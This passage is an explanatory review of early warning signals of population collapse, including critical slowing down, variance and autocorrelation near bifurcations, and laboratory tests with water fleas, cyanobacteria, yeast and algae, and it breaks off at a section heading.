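# Early warning signals of population collapse and whether adaptation masks them

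## What are early warning signals, and why should a failing population give them?

An early warning signal is a measurable change in a population's behaviour that tends to come before its collapse. Ecologists mostly look for slower recovery from small setbacks and wider swings in numbers, and a good record of counts is enough to look for either. A fishery manager who doesn't know how many boats a stock can support may still notice that it is taking longer to recover from each bad year. In *Early warning signals of extinction in deteriorating environments* (2010), Drake and Griffen argued that whether anyone can foresee an extinction depends on what is causing the decline. A worsening environment may push a population past a threshold beyond which extinction is almost certain, and they argued that recovery should slow before this happens.

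Critical slowing down means that a population recovers ever more slowly from small disturbances as it nears a threshold of collapse. The idea and its name come from physics. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) traces them to work on magnets, in which disturbances take longer to fade as the magnets near the temperature at which they lose their magnetism. In 1984, Wissel extended the result to a much wider class of systems, including populations.

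### Stable size and return rate

When a population is small and has food and room to spare, births outnumber deaths. As it grows, crowding and hunger reduce the difference until, at some size, the two balance. That size is stable if the population returns to it after a disturbance. For example, if a cold spring kills a tenth of the animals, the rest have more food, births outnumber deaths again, and the population recovers.

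The return rate, m, is how fast a small deviation from the stable population size dies away. A population below its stable size makes up a fixed proportion of the remaining shortfall in each unit of time. With m = 0.5 per week, a stock that is 100 fish short of its stable size will be about 61 short after one week and 37 short after two. *Prospects for Acoustically Monitoring Ecosystem Tipping Points* (Le Penru, Bury and colleagues, 2025) uses the common picture of a ball in a cup. Small knocks keep the ball moving, and the steeper the walls, the faster it rolls back.

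Outside pressure on a population, such as fishing, drought or a shrinking food supply, can build up slowly. A population recovers from a dip because births exceed losses at the reduced size. The pressure reduces that surplus, so the population still recovers, but more slowly. A tipping point is the level of pressure beyond which the population's present stable state no longer exists. As the pressure approaches that level, the surplus shrinks towards zero, and so does m.

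### Two routes to extinction

How a population declines depends on how well individuals survive and reproduce when there are few of them. If each individual runs the same risk of removal per unit of time, h, whatever the population size, then h is a horizontal line on a graph of growth rate per head against population size. The population holds steady wherever that line meets the growth curve.

In logistic growth, the simplest textbook case, the curve is a straight line that slopes down from the highest growth per head, when the population is close to zero, to no growth at the carrying capacity, the largest number that the habitat supports. The removal line crosses it once. As h increases, the crossing point moves left, and it reaches zero when h equals the highest growth rate per head. This is a transcritical bifurcation, a threshold at which the stable population size shrinks smoothly to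 zero. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, call it important but not catastrophic, and say an observer could probably see it coming from population numbers alone. Their example is an experiment in which water fleas died out as the experimenters reduced their food.

Some species do badly when they are sparse, because animals may fail to find mates or a small herd may fail to keep off predators. An Allee effect is growth that turns negative at low density for reasons like these. Kardar's commentary on *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point* explains how this happens in yeast feeding on table sugar. Yeast cells break the sugar down outside their walls, so each cell lives partly on what its neighbours release and feeds better in a dense culture. A sparse culture cannot digest the sugar effectively, and it dies out if an experimenter keeps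 diluting it.

With an Allee effect, the growth curve is a hump that is low for small populations, highest at some middle size and low again near capacity. The removal line now crosses it twice. The right-hand crossing is a stable size. The left-hand one is unstable, because a population slightly below it shrinks further and one slightly above it grows. As h increases, the line rises and the two crossings move closer together until they meet at the top of the hump. If h increases any further, the line no longer crosses the curve and the population drops abruptly, possibly from half of capacity. This change, in which a stable and an unstable population size meet and vanish, is called a fold bifurcation.

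Removal can produce the same result. Le Penru and colleagues describe songbird trapping in Asia, where the catch may level off once demand for caged birds is met. If trappers take a roughly fixed number of birds, each remaining bird's risk rises as the population shrinks, and sparse populations decline proportionally faster than dense ones.

The two routes also differ in how easily the collapse can be reversed. Under logistic growth, a few survivors will rebuild the population as soon as removal falls back below the highest growth rate. After a fold, easing the pressure slightly isn't enough for recovery, because the remaining population is below the unstable size and keeps shrinking. Ecologists call this hysteresis.

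### From slow recovery to variance and autocorrelation

Researchers can rarely disturb a wild population on purpose and time its recovery. But weather, disease and chance disturb it constantly, and how these shocks accumulate depends on m.

Let y be the population's deviation from its stable size. As long as y stays small, a linear equation describes it well:

dy/dt = −m·y + random shocks of size s

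The first term pulls the population back. The second adds independent random shocks, which alone would increase the variance by s² per unit of time.

To get the variance, follow one shock. After a time u, only a fraction exp(−mu) of it remains. The deviation seen today is the sum of what remains of every past shock, and because the shocks are independent their variances add up. A shock of age u contributes in proportion to s²·exp(−2mu). Adding these contributions over all ages gives

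variance = s²/(2m)

The smaller m is, the longer each shock affects the population, and the more widely the population swings as the effects of old shocks add to those of recent ones.

Autocorrelation is how closely a population's deviation at one time resembles its deviation at the time before. One time step after a deviation y, what remains of it is y·exp(−m), plus some fresh shocks that have nothing to do with y. Hence

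autocorrelation over one time step = exp(−m)

This runs from near 0 for a population that recovers at once to 1 for one that does not recover. Le Penru and colleagues give both derivations in full, writing λ for −m. They also derive a version for species whose generations do not overlap, in which the deviation shrinks to a fraction a of itself each generation, the autocorrelation is a, and the variance is s²/(1 − a²).

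The formulas hold only for small deviations. At m = 0 they give an infinite variance, which is impossible in a real population. One of the widening swings is likely to wipe out the population well before m reaches 0.

### A worked example

Kéfi, Dakos and colleagues (2013), in *Early warning signals also precede non-catastrophic transitions*, used logistic growth with proportional removal as their model of a transcritical bifurcation. With a reproduction rate of 1, a carrying capacity K and a removal rate h, the number of individuals N changes as

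dN/dt = N(1 − N/K) − hN

Setting this to zero gives a stable size of K(1 − h). Differentiating the right-hand side at that size gives −(1 − h), so the return rate is m = 1 − h. In this model, m equals the growth margin, the reproduction rate at low density minus the removal rate. The population cannot persist when the margin falls below zero.

When h rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the return rate falls from 0.5 to 0.1, so a typical deviation lasts ten time units instead of two. The variance rises from s² to 5s², and autocorrelation rises from exp(−0.5), about 0.61, to exp(−0.1), about 0.90. The mean also drops from half of capacity to a tenth, so the counts alone would show that the population was in trouble, without any statistical indicator.

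An Allee effect changes that. Let x be the population as a share of its capacity, and let growth per head be 4x(1 − x), which also peaks at 1. The stable and unstable sizes are ½ ± ½√(1 − h), and they meet at x = ½ when h reaches 1. The table compares the two models at the same removal rates.

| Removal rate h | Logistic: stable size | Logistic: return rate | Allee effect: stable size | Allee effect: unstable size | Allee effect: return rate |
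|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 2.41 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.22 |

In the logistic model, the stable size as a share of capacity and the return rate are the same number, so measuring recovery adds little to counting the population if the capacity is known. With the Allee effect, the stable size falls by about a third between h = 0.5 and h = 0.99, while the return rate falls by more than nine tenths and, with shocks of constant size, the variance grows elevenfold. Between 0.9 and 0.99, a population that looks fairly healthy loses nearly three quarters of its speed of recovery. The unstable size has also risen to within a tenth of capacity of the stable size, so a single bad season could start the collapse before h reaches 1. An early warning signal would be useful here because the mean population size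 may hardly change before a fold.

The signals do not distinguish between kinds of threshold. Kéfi and colleagues found that variance and autocorrelation rose before both fold and transcritical bifurcations. They also rose, less steeply, in a model where numbers declined smoothly with no threshold. A rise is evidence that a population has become more sensitive to shocks, but reading it as a forecast of collapse can lead to a false alarm. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes also discuss models with an Allee effect in which both indicators fall as the population approaches the threshold.

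The change in variance also depends on s. The fivefold rise assumes shocks of constant size, as Kéfi and colleagues did. If a bad winter kills a fixed proportion of the population, s shrinks as the population does, and the variance in the logistic example falls to a fifth of its starting value. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, still rises by a factor of about 2.2. With constant shocks it rises elevenfold, mostly because the mean has dropped. Autocorrelation is the same either way, since s does not appear in its formula.

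### Computing the signals from a series of counts

Real population counts contain trends, seasonal cycles and gaps, and nobody knows the stable size in advance. Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2012) set out a procedure in *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series* and tried it on simulated data with a known threshold. They modelled a harvested stock whose threshold, a fold, lay at a grazing rate of about 2.604. They raised the rate from 1 to just past that point over 1,000 time steps, and the stock collapsed at around step 970. They analysed only the data before the collapse.

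The analyst first detrends the counts, because a steady decline makes counts similar from one week to the next and inflates both variance and autocorrelation. This means fitting a smooth curve through the series, subtracting it and keeping the residuals, the short-term ups and downs around the curve. How much to smooth is a matter of judgement, but a curve that follows the counts too closely will remove the slow fluctuations the analyst is looking for.

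The next step is to calculate the indicators within a moving window. Dakos and colleagues used a window half the length of the series, 485 points. They computed the autocorrelation and standard deviation of the residuals inside it, then moved the window forward and repeated the calculation to the end of the series. This turns one series of counts into a new series for each indicator. Longer windows give steadier estimates but blur recent change. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes put the minimum at 30 to 50 observations per window, which rules out many wildlife surveys that produce one count a year.

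The analyst then checks whether the indicator is rising. The usual measure is Kendall's τ, which is based on how many pairs of points in the series rise and how many fall. It ranges from −1, if the indicator always falls, to 1, if it always rises. For autocorrelation in the simulated stock, Dakos and colleagues found a τ of 0.944 with detrending and 0.911 without.

Neighbouring windows share almost all of their data, so the indicator drifts smoothly up or down even when no threshold is approaching. Even a τ of 0.9 is therefore not conclusive on its own. To see how large a τ chance alone would produce, Dakos and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model with no approaching threshold to their residuals, used it to generate 1,000 artificial series, and ran each one through the same steps. The real trend counts as evidence only if few of the artificial series have a τ as large.

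A better check, where possible, is to monitor a comparable population under no added pressure. Laboratories can keep undisturbed replicates beside the stressed ones. This is harder outdoors, but Carpenter and colleagues did it with two neighbouring lakes in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011). They added top predators to one lake over three years to destabilise its food web and monitored the other as a reference. Warning signals appeared in the manipulated lake more than a year before its food web had finished changing. If a hot summer makes both lakes more variable, researchers with a reference lake are much less likely to mistake the change for an approaching threshold.

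To detect these signals, an observer has to count the population at intervals shorter than its recovery time and keep counting for as long as the pressure takes to build up. If ten time units pass between counts, the autocorrelation in the logistic example is below 0.01 at h = 0.5 and only 0.37 at h = 0.9, so most of the signal is lost. Le Penru and colleagues cite a study of the Amazon that estimated the forest's recovery time at about 1.2 months and used over twenty years of monthly satellite data. They also advise checking that variance and autocorrelation rise together, since a single freak drought can raise variance alone.

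Skewness and flickering are two other signals that appear often in this literature. Skewness measures how lopsided the fluctuations are. Near a fold, the unstable population size is just below the stable one, and the population returns to the stable size more slowly from below than from above. It therefore spends longer at low sizes, and its distribution develops a tail on that side. Flickering is a series of brief jumps into the alternative state and back, which happens when shocks are strong and both states exist. If the alternative state is extinction, a population that reaches it cannot return without immigrants, so flickering is of limited use as a sign of extinction.

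### Populations that change under pressure

The formulas above assume that a population's members don't change, so the reproduction rate stays at 1 while the removal rate climbs. But real populations can adapt. Adaptation is heritable change that makes a population better able to survive or reproduce under the pressure it faces, as when most fish in a stock come to descend from the few that slipped through the nets. Evolutionary rescue occurs when adaptation saves a population that would otherwise have died out. In the logistic model, adaptation raises the reproduction rate or lowers the removal rate. The difference between these rates is the return rate, and both the variance and the autocorrelation depend on it.

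## Do the signals appear in laboratory populations?

Early warning signals have appeared in most of the laboratory populations that researchers have pushed to collapse, though not always the same signals. Drake and Griffen kept replicate populations of the water flea *Daphnia magna*, a freshwater crustacean a few millimetres long. They gave some populations less and less food until they died out, and kept others in a constant environment. In the deteriorating populations, four statistical indicators showed evidence of the approaching threshold as early as 110 days, or about eight generations, before the populations crossed it. The populations in constant conditions showed no such patterns. Two indices that combined several indicators improved the prediction.

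### Why the undisturbed populations mattered

Drake and Griffen also analysed the deteriorating populations on their own, as a field ecologist would have to, and found the signals harder to read. The difficulty came from transients, the changes a population goes through before it settles down. A newly founded culture often multiplies fast, overshoots what its food can support and falls back before it levels off. These swings raise the variance even though the population is in no danger. If conditions start to worsen soon afterwards, the variance first falls as the population settles and then rises as its environment deteriorates, so a test for a steady rise over the whole series may find little.

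Reference populations founded in the same way go through the same transient, so comparing the two groups date by date removes most of it and leaves the effect of the deterioration. An ecologist who starts counting a wild population after its decline has begun can no longer collect this baseline.

The water fleas most likely crossed a transcritical bifurcation, where a population declines gradually to zero, so falling counts would also have shown that collapse was approaching. The signals would be more useful before a fold bifurcation, where counts may fall little before an abrupt collapse.

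### Cyanobacteria in strong light

Veraart, Faassen and colleagues (2012), in *Recovery rates reflect distance to a tipping point in a living system*, tested a fold with cyanobacteria, which are photosynthetic bacteria. Too much light inhibits their photosynthesis. Cells in a dense culture shade one another, so a dense culture can survive light that would kill a thin one. This acts as an Allee effect, and above a critical light level even a dense culture collapses.

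The researchers disturbed the population slightly under different conditions and measured how fast it recovered. Recovery slowed as the light approached the critical level, and this happened over a wide range of conditions, not only just before collapse. Autocorrelation in the population's small natural fluctuations also rose. A later paper, *Hysteresis in an experimental phytoplankton population*, reported hysteresis in light-stressed cyanobacteria, as expected after a fold bifurcation.

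### Mapping a fold in yeast

In *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point Leading to Population Collapse*, Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012) criticized the water flea and cyanobacteria studies for not locating their thresholds directly by experiment. They began their own study by mapping the threshold for yeast grown on table sugar, the system described in Kardar's commentary.

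Every day they moved a small part of each culture into fresh medium containing 2% sucrose and discarded the rest. At a dilution factor of 750, one cell in 750 is transferred, so dilution acts as a death rate. To maintain its numbers, the culture must multiply 750-fold before the next transfer, which takes about 9.6 doublings. At a factor of 1,400, it needs about 10.5. Cells grow about 40% faster at intermediate densities than at low ones, so at some dilution factors only a dense culture can replace the cells it loses.

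To find the stable and unstable sizes, the researchers started cultures at many different densities and divided each day's density by that of the day before. A ratio of 1 means the culture is holding steady. At a dilution factor of 750, for example, the ratio was 1 at two densities. Cultures that started above the lower density converged on the higher one, and those that started below the lower density died out. Some replicates that started very close to the lower density survived and others went extinct, because small random disturbances decided the outcome.

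The team did this for eight dilution factors. At a factor of 250, every population reached a stable size. Between 500 and 1,600, survival depended on the starting density. As the factor rose, the measured stable density fell and the unstable density rose until they met, as at the fold in the textbook model, and every population collapsed whatever its starting density.

The researchers then tested how large a shock the populations could survive. They let cultures settle for four days at different dilution factors and then exposed them to 30 grams of salt per litre for one day. Cultures at low dilution factors recovered. At higher factors, the salt pushed cultures below the unstable density and they went extinct after it was gone, even though they had been stable before the shock and their dilution factor never changed.

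### Fluctuations near the fold

To measure the warning signals, Dai, Vorselen and colleagues let the cultures settle at each dilution factor, then followed at least 46 replicates for five days. The coefficient of variation and the standard deviation both began to rise at a dilution factor of about 1,000, well before the fold. By the highest factors, the coefficient of variation had risen more than fourfold and the standard deviation had more than doubled. This difference suggests that mean density fell by roughly half, so wider fluctuations explain only part of the rise in the coefficient of variation.

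Autocorrelation time is the time over which a population's deviations remain similar to one another, and in the linear model it equals 1/m, where m is the return rate. It rose from less than two days to more than a week, with most of the increase at factors above 1,200. In the linear model, this means that m fell from above 0.5 per day to below about 0.14, and that the autocorrelation from one day to the next rose from at most 0.61 to at least 0.87. The researchers also estimated the return time separately, by fitting a curve to the way populations approached their stable size, and it increased too. The theory predicts that the two times are equal, so this helps confirm that the longer autocorrelation came from slower recovery.

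Skewness showed no consistent trend. Simulations of the yeast suggested that the sample was too small to reveal a change, and that skewness should shrink as the population approached the fold. In the model, recovery weakened both above and below the stable size as dilution increased, so the fluctuations widened without becoming more lopsided.

These results are strong evidence for the theory, but they come from populations held at fixed distances from the threshold. A forecaster has to detect the change in a population that is already approaching the threshold.

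### Yeast under steadily rising pressure

Dai, Korolev and Gore (2015), in *Relation between stability and resilience determines the performance of early warning signals*, drove yeast to collapse in two ways. In one experiment they kept the cultures at a dilution factor of 500 for four days and then raised the factor by 10% a day to more than 2,500. In the other they cut the sucrose by 20% a day. Both sets of populations collapsed within about three weeks. Another group stayed at a dilution factor of 500 throughout, and its early warning indicators showed no trend.

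As dilution rose, the indicators increased substantially at least three days before the estimated tipping point. That is about 30 generations for yeast growing at that pace, compared with eight generations of warning in the water fleas. But someone who has to act on the warning may care more about days than generations, and three days would leave little time to stop a pressure that had been building for over two weeks.

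The team measured the trends with Kendall's τ. For the coefficient of variation, τ was 0.71 under rising dilution and 0.59 under falling sucrose, and chance would very rarely produce either value. For autocorrelation time, τ was only 0.27 and 0.09 respectively, and neither value was statistically significant. The team describes both indicators as increasing before collapse, and their plots may well show that, but the test supports a trend over the whole run only for the coefficient of variation.

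Falling sucrose gave a weaker warning than rising dilution. The speed of deterioration might have explained this, so the researchers repeated the comparison with cultures held at fixed sucrose levels and mapped a second fold, but the difference remained. To compare the two pressures, they expressed distance from collapse as resilience, the number of individuals a population can lose before it falls below its unstable size. For the same loss of resilience, the coefficient of variation rose more under dilution than under sucrose shortage.

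Variance and autocorrelation depend on the return rate, whereas resilience depends on the distance between the stable and unstable population sizes. Both the return rate and resilience reach zero at a fold bifurcation, but they can decline at different rates before then. Dilution slowed recovery early, while the populations could still survive a large loss. Sucrose shortage slowed recovery less for the same loss of resilience. Salt, the third pressure tested, fell between the two.

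Resilience and the return rate can move in opposite directions if two pressures change at once. The researchers found this in a model of their yeast when they reduced the carrying capacity and the dilution factor together. They compare this to a wildlife population that keeps losing habitat while people kill fewer of the animals.

The simple Allee model, with growth per head of 4x(1 − x), shows roughly how this can happen. In a habitat that can hold 1,000 animals, with a removal rate of 0.9, the stable size is 658 and the unstable size is 342, so the population can lose 316 animals and still recover. Its return rate is 0.83. If the habitat shrinks to hold 600 animals while protection lowers the removal rate to 0.8, the population can lose only 268 animals, but its return rate rises to 1.29. Autocorrelation over one time step drops from 0.44 to 0.27, and if shocks stay the same size, the variance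 falls by about a third. The coefficient of variation still rises by about a fifth because the mean has dropped.

Whether this population is in more danger depends on the shocks it faces. A flood that drowns 300 animals would now destroy it, although the original population would have recovered. But a disease that kills half the animals would have pushed the original population below its unstable size, while the present, smaller population would survive. Dai, Korolev and Gore recognise this problem and suggest using the ratio of the stable to the unstable size when losses are proportional to the population.

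### Connected populations

The cultures described so far were isolated, but most wild populations exchange individuals with their neighbours. Dai's thesis, *Spatio-temporal dynamics before population collapse* (2014), describes experiments with yeast populations connected by dispersal. Indicators based on fluctuations still rose before collapse, but by less than in isolated populations. Dispersal smooths out some of the local variation because immigrants from fuller neighbours help to refill a population that dips, while an unusually large population sends out more cells than it receives.

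But dispersal also makes another measurement possible. Suppose one stretch in a row of populations has very bad conditions. Density is low there and just outside it, because the neighbours lose emigrants to the bad stretch and get few in return. Farther away, density returns to normal, over a distance Dai calls the recovery length. Near a tipping point, the neighbours grow back more slowly from their losses, so the effect of the bad stretch reaches farther. In the experiments, recovery length increased substantially before the populations collapsed.

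An ecologist could estimate a recovery length from a survey across space instead of years of counts from one place. Dai, Vorselen and colleagues had hoped for such an indicator because long time series are often hard to obtain in the field. The estimate requires a sharp boundary between poor and good habitat, and enough sites on the good side to show where density levels off.

### A producer and a parasite

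Interactions between kinds of organism complicated the warning signals more than dispersal did. Chen, Sanchez and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamics of a producer-parasite ecosystem on the brink of collapse*, added a second yeast strain to the culture. The producer strain makes invertase, the enzyme that breaks down sucrose. The parasite strain lacks the gene for it and lives on sugar that the producers release. About 99% of that sugar drifts away from the cell that made it, so the parasites get plenty without using resources to make the enzyme.

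The mixed cultures collapsed at dilution factors above about 2,000. As dilution increased, the parasites became scarcer but the producers became more numerous, reaching their highest density close to the tipping point. The producers grew better because fewer parasites were competing with them for sugar. Someone who counted only producers would have concluded that conditions were improving as the whole system approached collapse.

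Even so, the coefficient of variation rose sharply in both strains, including the producers, whose mean was rising. The researchers measured this by comparing 20 replicates at each dilution factor on the last day of the experiment. Neither strain taken separately showed a statistically significant increase in autocorrelation or return time.

When producers are abundant, parasites multiply on their sugar. The parasites then crowd out the producers, the sugar runs short, and the parasites decline. On a graph with one strain on each axis, a disturbed culture spirals in towards its stable point. Chen and colleagues started replicates from 30 different mixtures of the strains at each of eight dilution factors, from 50 to 1,600, and fitted a linear model to the spirals. The model gives the fraction of a deviation that remains after one day (the magnitude of the dominant eigenvalue) and the angle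 through which the culture turns around the stable point in that day.

At a dilution factor of 1,333, the remaining fraction was 0.83 ± 0.11 and the angle was 39 degrees, so a deviation halves in a little under four days and a full turn takes about nine days. As dilution approached the tipping point, the remaining fraction rose towards 1, but the angle did not change noticeably. The rise in the remaining fraction is critical slowing down in the system as a whole.

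The turning limits how high the autocorrelation of one strain can rise. In a population that returns directly to its stable size, autocorrelation approaches 1 as recovery slows. In one that circles by 39 degrees a day, it can approach only the cosine of that angle, about 0.78, because each day's deviation has moved partway to the opposite side of the cycle by the next day. The possible increase is therefore smaller, and Chen and colleagues had a fairly small sample in which to detect it. Measuring the two strains together solved the problem, but this requires knowing that the second strain exists.

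### Warmed algae

In *Early warning signals detect critical impacts of experimental warming*, Jarvis, McCann and colleagues (2016) looked for the signals under rising temperature. They grew the green alga *Chlorella vulgaris* in 15 flasks, three at each of five temperatures from 15 to 35 °C, for 64 days. Every week or so they replaced about 40% of the algae with fresh medium and watched the cultures recover.

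Growth was fastest at 20 °C and, according to the fitted curve, fell to zero at 27 °C. All the cultures at 35 °C were extinct by day 18, and those at 30 °C by day 48. The cultures at 15, 20 and 25 °C lasted the whole experiment, although one of the three at 25 °C began to decline rapidly near the end. The cultures at 25 °C recovered more slowly after each removal than the cooler ones, and their numbers varied more.

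The paper's claim to have observed critical slowing down rests largely on a model. The researchers put the growth rates measured in their flasks into a discrete-time logistic model and found that recovery slowed and autocorrelation rose as the temperature approached the threshold. In that model, a small deviation from equilibrium shrinks to a fraction 1 − r of itself at each step, where r is the growth rate. Recovery must therefore slow as r falls to zero, so this result adds little to the measured decline in growth.

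The flasks provide a more independent test, but a small one, because populations survived at only three temperatures. One of these, 15 °C, is below the optimum, which leaves two on the way to the upper threshold. Jarvis and colleagues acknowledge that they would need data from more temperatures between the optimum and the threshold to judge whether the cultures themselves slowed down. The observed coefficient of variation rose with warming, but much of that variation came from removals the researchers imposed, so it is weaker evidence of how a population would respond to natural shocks.

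### Heat, salt and antibiotics

Some lethal pressures do not produce a sharp threshold. Ordway, King and colleagues (2020), in *Phase transition behaviour in yeast and bacterial populations under stress*, exposed yeast to heat or salt, with at least three cultures at each stress level, and measured growth daily for eight days. They removed the Allee effect that sucrose creates by feeding the yeast glucose, which cells can absorb without help from their neighbours.

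As salt increased, growth declined gradually until it stopped, with little fluctuation and no identifiable tipping point. Under heat, by contrast, growth dropped abruptly at around 39.5 °C, and fluctuations were much larger there than at other temperatures. Cultures adjusted quickly at 37 to 39 °C, recovered only after a long delay at 39.5 to 40.5 °C, and failed to recover above that.

Ordway and colleagues discuss the possibility that heat causes a steeper decline than salt because, over a narrow range of temperatures, it destroys one or a few enzymes that the cell needs to grow. Yeast has several ways of coping with salt, which could explain the gentler decline. Salt did lead to a fold in the sucrose experiments. The strains and conditions differed, but the contrast fits the theory, since only the cells in the sucrose experiments depended on their neighbours for food.

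The team also grew the bacterium *Escherichia coli* with ten antibiotics, each at 40 concentrations with six replicates. Ciprofloxacin, streptomycin and kanamycin caused sharp drops in growth, while chloramphenicol and spectinomycin caused gradual ones. Knowing how a drug works didn't help much in predicting which kind of drop it would cause. For example, kanamycin and spectinomycin both block protein production, but growth dropped sharply with kanamycin and gradually with spectinomycin.

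This study is weaker evidence for early warning signals than the earlier yeast work. The researchers diluted each yeast culture back to the same starting density whenever it had grown, so it had no stable population size to return to. They measured variation in growth rate, and the bacteria grew for only one day. The large fluctuations near 39.5 °C may also have a simpler explanation. Where growth drops steeply with temperature, slight differences between cultures or water baths will cause large differences in growth, even without slow recovery.

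### Comparing the indicators

The table lists the results by population. "Recovery" includes both direct measurements and estimates from a fitted model.

| Population and pressure | Signals that appeared | Signals that were absent or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Water fleas, worsening conditions | All four indicators | Harder to read without reference populations |
| Cyanobacteria, stronger light | Slower recovery, higher autocorrelation | — |
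| Yeast, fixed dilution factors | Higher variation, longer autocorrelation, slower recovery | Skewness |
| Yeast, dilution rising daily | Higher variation | Trend in autocorrelation not significant |
| Yeast, sucrose falling daily | Higher variation, but a weaker rise | Trend in autocorrelation not significant |
| Connected yeast, approaching collapse | Muted rise in fluctuations, longer recovery length | — |
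| Producer and parasite yeast, fixed dilution factors | Higher variation in both strains, slower recovery of the pair | Autocorrelation and return time of each strain |
| Algae, fixed temperatures | Higher variation | Too few temperatures to confirm slower recovery |
| Yeast on glucose, heat | Higher variation in growth | — |
| Yeast on glucose, salt | None | No sharp threshold |

Variation was the most consistent warning signal in the yeast experiments. It rose under dilution and sucrose shortage, and in both strains of the mixed culture when autocorrelation failed as a signal. It is also easier to measure than autocorrelation when there are replicates, because counts from a single day show how much the cultures differ. But larger shocks or a falling mean can also raise variation. Autocorrelation is less affected by these, but it needs more data.

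The evidence for skewness is mixed. Dai, Vorselen and colleagues cite the water fleas and the manipulated lake as experimental support for it, but found no such signal in their own yeast. *No evidence of critical slowing down in two endangered Hawaiian honeycreepers*, a study of wild birds, notes that most published research finds little consistency between the signals within a study, even though many of them are mathematically related. Some laboratory researchers have also used other measurements, such as body size in Clements and Ozgul (2016), *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse*, and movement in Cerini, Jackson and colleagues (2025), *Multivariate signals of population collapse in a high‐throughput ecological experiment*.

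### What replicates add

With replicates, a researcher can measure in days what would take months in a single population. Dai, Vorselen and colleagues followed at least 46 cultures for five days at each dilution factor, which gives at least 184 pairs of consecutive daily counts. The standard error of an autocorrelation ρ estimated from n pairs is roughly √((1 − ρ²)/n). For an autocorrelation of 0.61, that is about 0.06 with 184 pairs, which is small enough to detect the increase from 0.61 to 0.87 easily. One culture followed for the same five days gives four pairs and a standard error of about 0.40, which is too large to detect that increase.

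Collecting 184 pairs from a single culture would require counting it every day for half a year under constant pressure. But the pressure on a population at risk of collapse is usually changing. In the experiment where dilution rose by 10% a day, it went from 500 to 2,500 in 17 days, so a single culture would have collapsed long before it yielded enough data. Half a year is also long enough for yeast to evolve, since even the mixed cultures went through about 100 generations.

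Replicates also make it easier to separate the signal from background changes. Dai, Vorselen and colleagues subtracted each day's average across all the replicates to remove anything that affected every culture alike, such as a slightly richer batch of medium. With a single series, an analyst has to estimate the background from the same counts that contain the signal.

Cultures kept at the same dilution factor can also show how much chance matters. Some of the yeast cultures that started near the unstable density survived, while others in the same conditions died. An observer with only one culture would have seen either a recovery or an extinction, and could easily have attributed it to the weather or the food rather than to chance. The researchers could locate the tipping point only because they had many populations and could let some die, which is not possible with the last stock of a fish.

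Laboratory researchers can use controls to guard against some false alarms, and they know in advance which populations they will push to collapse. A manager watching one wild population has neither advantage. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), by Boettiger and Hastings, examined how often an indicator would raise a false alarm, and how often it would miss a real approach to a threshold, without replicates, controls or hindsight. For common indicators, these error rates could be high even under favourable assumptions. An indicator based on an explicit model of the population did better, but it requires a model that fits the population reasonably well. The general signals were appealing because they did not require such a model.

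## When do the signals fail even if nothing adapts?

An early warning signal can be absent before a collapse or appear in a population that is safe. Both failures occur in models where populations don't evolve, so a missing signal is not by itself evidence that adaptation has hidden it, and causes other than adaptation have to be ruled out first.

### Slowing that the counts do not show

Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, modelled a predator that eats only the adults of its prey. Eating adults reduces births, so the juveniles are less crowded and mature faster into adults the predator can eat. When predators are scarce, juveniles crowd together, few of them mature, and the remaining predators go hungry, which acts as an Allee effect. Raising the predator's death rate brought the system to a fold, and the predators collapsed.

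They added small random shocks and calculated the coefficient of variation and the autocorrelation from 50,000 time units of data at each death rate, far more than a field ecologist could collect. The predators and the adult prey gave no clear warning, whichever group the shocks hit. The juveniles gave a warning only if the shocks hit juveniles alone or hit all three groups independently. When the shocks hit only adults, or hit every group alike, as a hard winter might, no group gave any warning. Autocorrelation even fell in all three groups as the collapse approached.

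Critical slowing down still occurs in this model, but only for a disturbance that consists almost entirely of a change in juvenile numbers. A shock might leave too few juveniles and a normal number of adults, or too few adults and too many predators, and these disturbances die away at different speeds. As the fold approaches, recovery from the juvenile disturbance slows to a halt, while the disturbances caused by shocks to adults die away faster. Boerlijst and colleagues point out that monitoring of marine fish often covers only the older age groups, so it could miss a signal in the juveniles. They found silent collapses in two published models but left open how common these are in nature.

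Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, worked out how much of the signal survives when an observer measures the wrong thing. They treat the measurement as a mixture of a part that slows down near the fold and a part that keeps fluctuating as before. Near a fold, the return rate shrinks with the square root of the remaining distance to the tipping point. Since variance is s²/(2m), the variance of the slowing part grows as one over that square root. If d is the share of the original distance that remains, then

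variance of the measurement = v/√d + w

where v is the starting variance of the slowing part and w is the variance of the steady part. As d approaches zero the first term grows without limit, so the signal must eventually appear unless the measurement contains none of the slowing part.

But the warning may come too late. Suppose an observer raises the alarm when the variance is 50% above its starting level. If w is zero, this happens 56% of the way to the tipping point. If w equals v, it happens 75% of the way there, and if w is ten times v, about 98%. In the last case, an observer who overlooked the steady part, w, and used the variance to calculate the remaining distance would get 44%, when the true figure was about 2%. A chance shock would probably have caused a real population to collapse before then.

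This result assumes that shocks keep disturbing the part of the system that slows down. In the predator model, shocks to adults barely disturb that part, so the signal can be missing altogether. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen also considered shocks that persist, such as runs of bad years. These raise autocorrelation even far from a threshold, so an analyst needs longer windows to detect a further increase.

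### Collapses without slowing

In some models, recovery does not slow before the collapse. Boettiger and colleagues review several, including one of a prey population with an Allee effect whose numbers swing chaotically, meaning irregularly and without outside shocks. Beyond a certain level of predation, the swings carry the population below the size it needs to sustain itself, and it dies out. Variance falls as predation approaches that level, although autocorrelation rises. Another model has a food chain of three species spread over six patches of habitat. A slight increase in environmental variability wipes out the top predator, with no earlier change in the variance or skewness of any species' numbers.

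Collapse can also spread from place to place. In some models of dryland vegetation, a bare patch starts to expand once conditions pass a certain point and can take over the whole landscape. A site on its own might not collapse until conditions were much worse, so each site may still recover quickly from small disturbances when the bare patch starts to expand.

### Pressure that rises too fast

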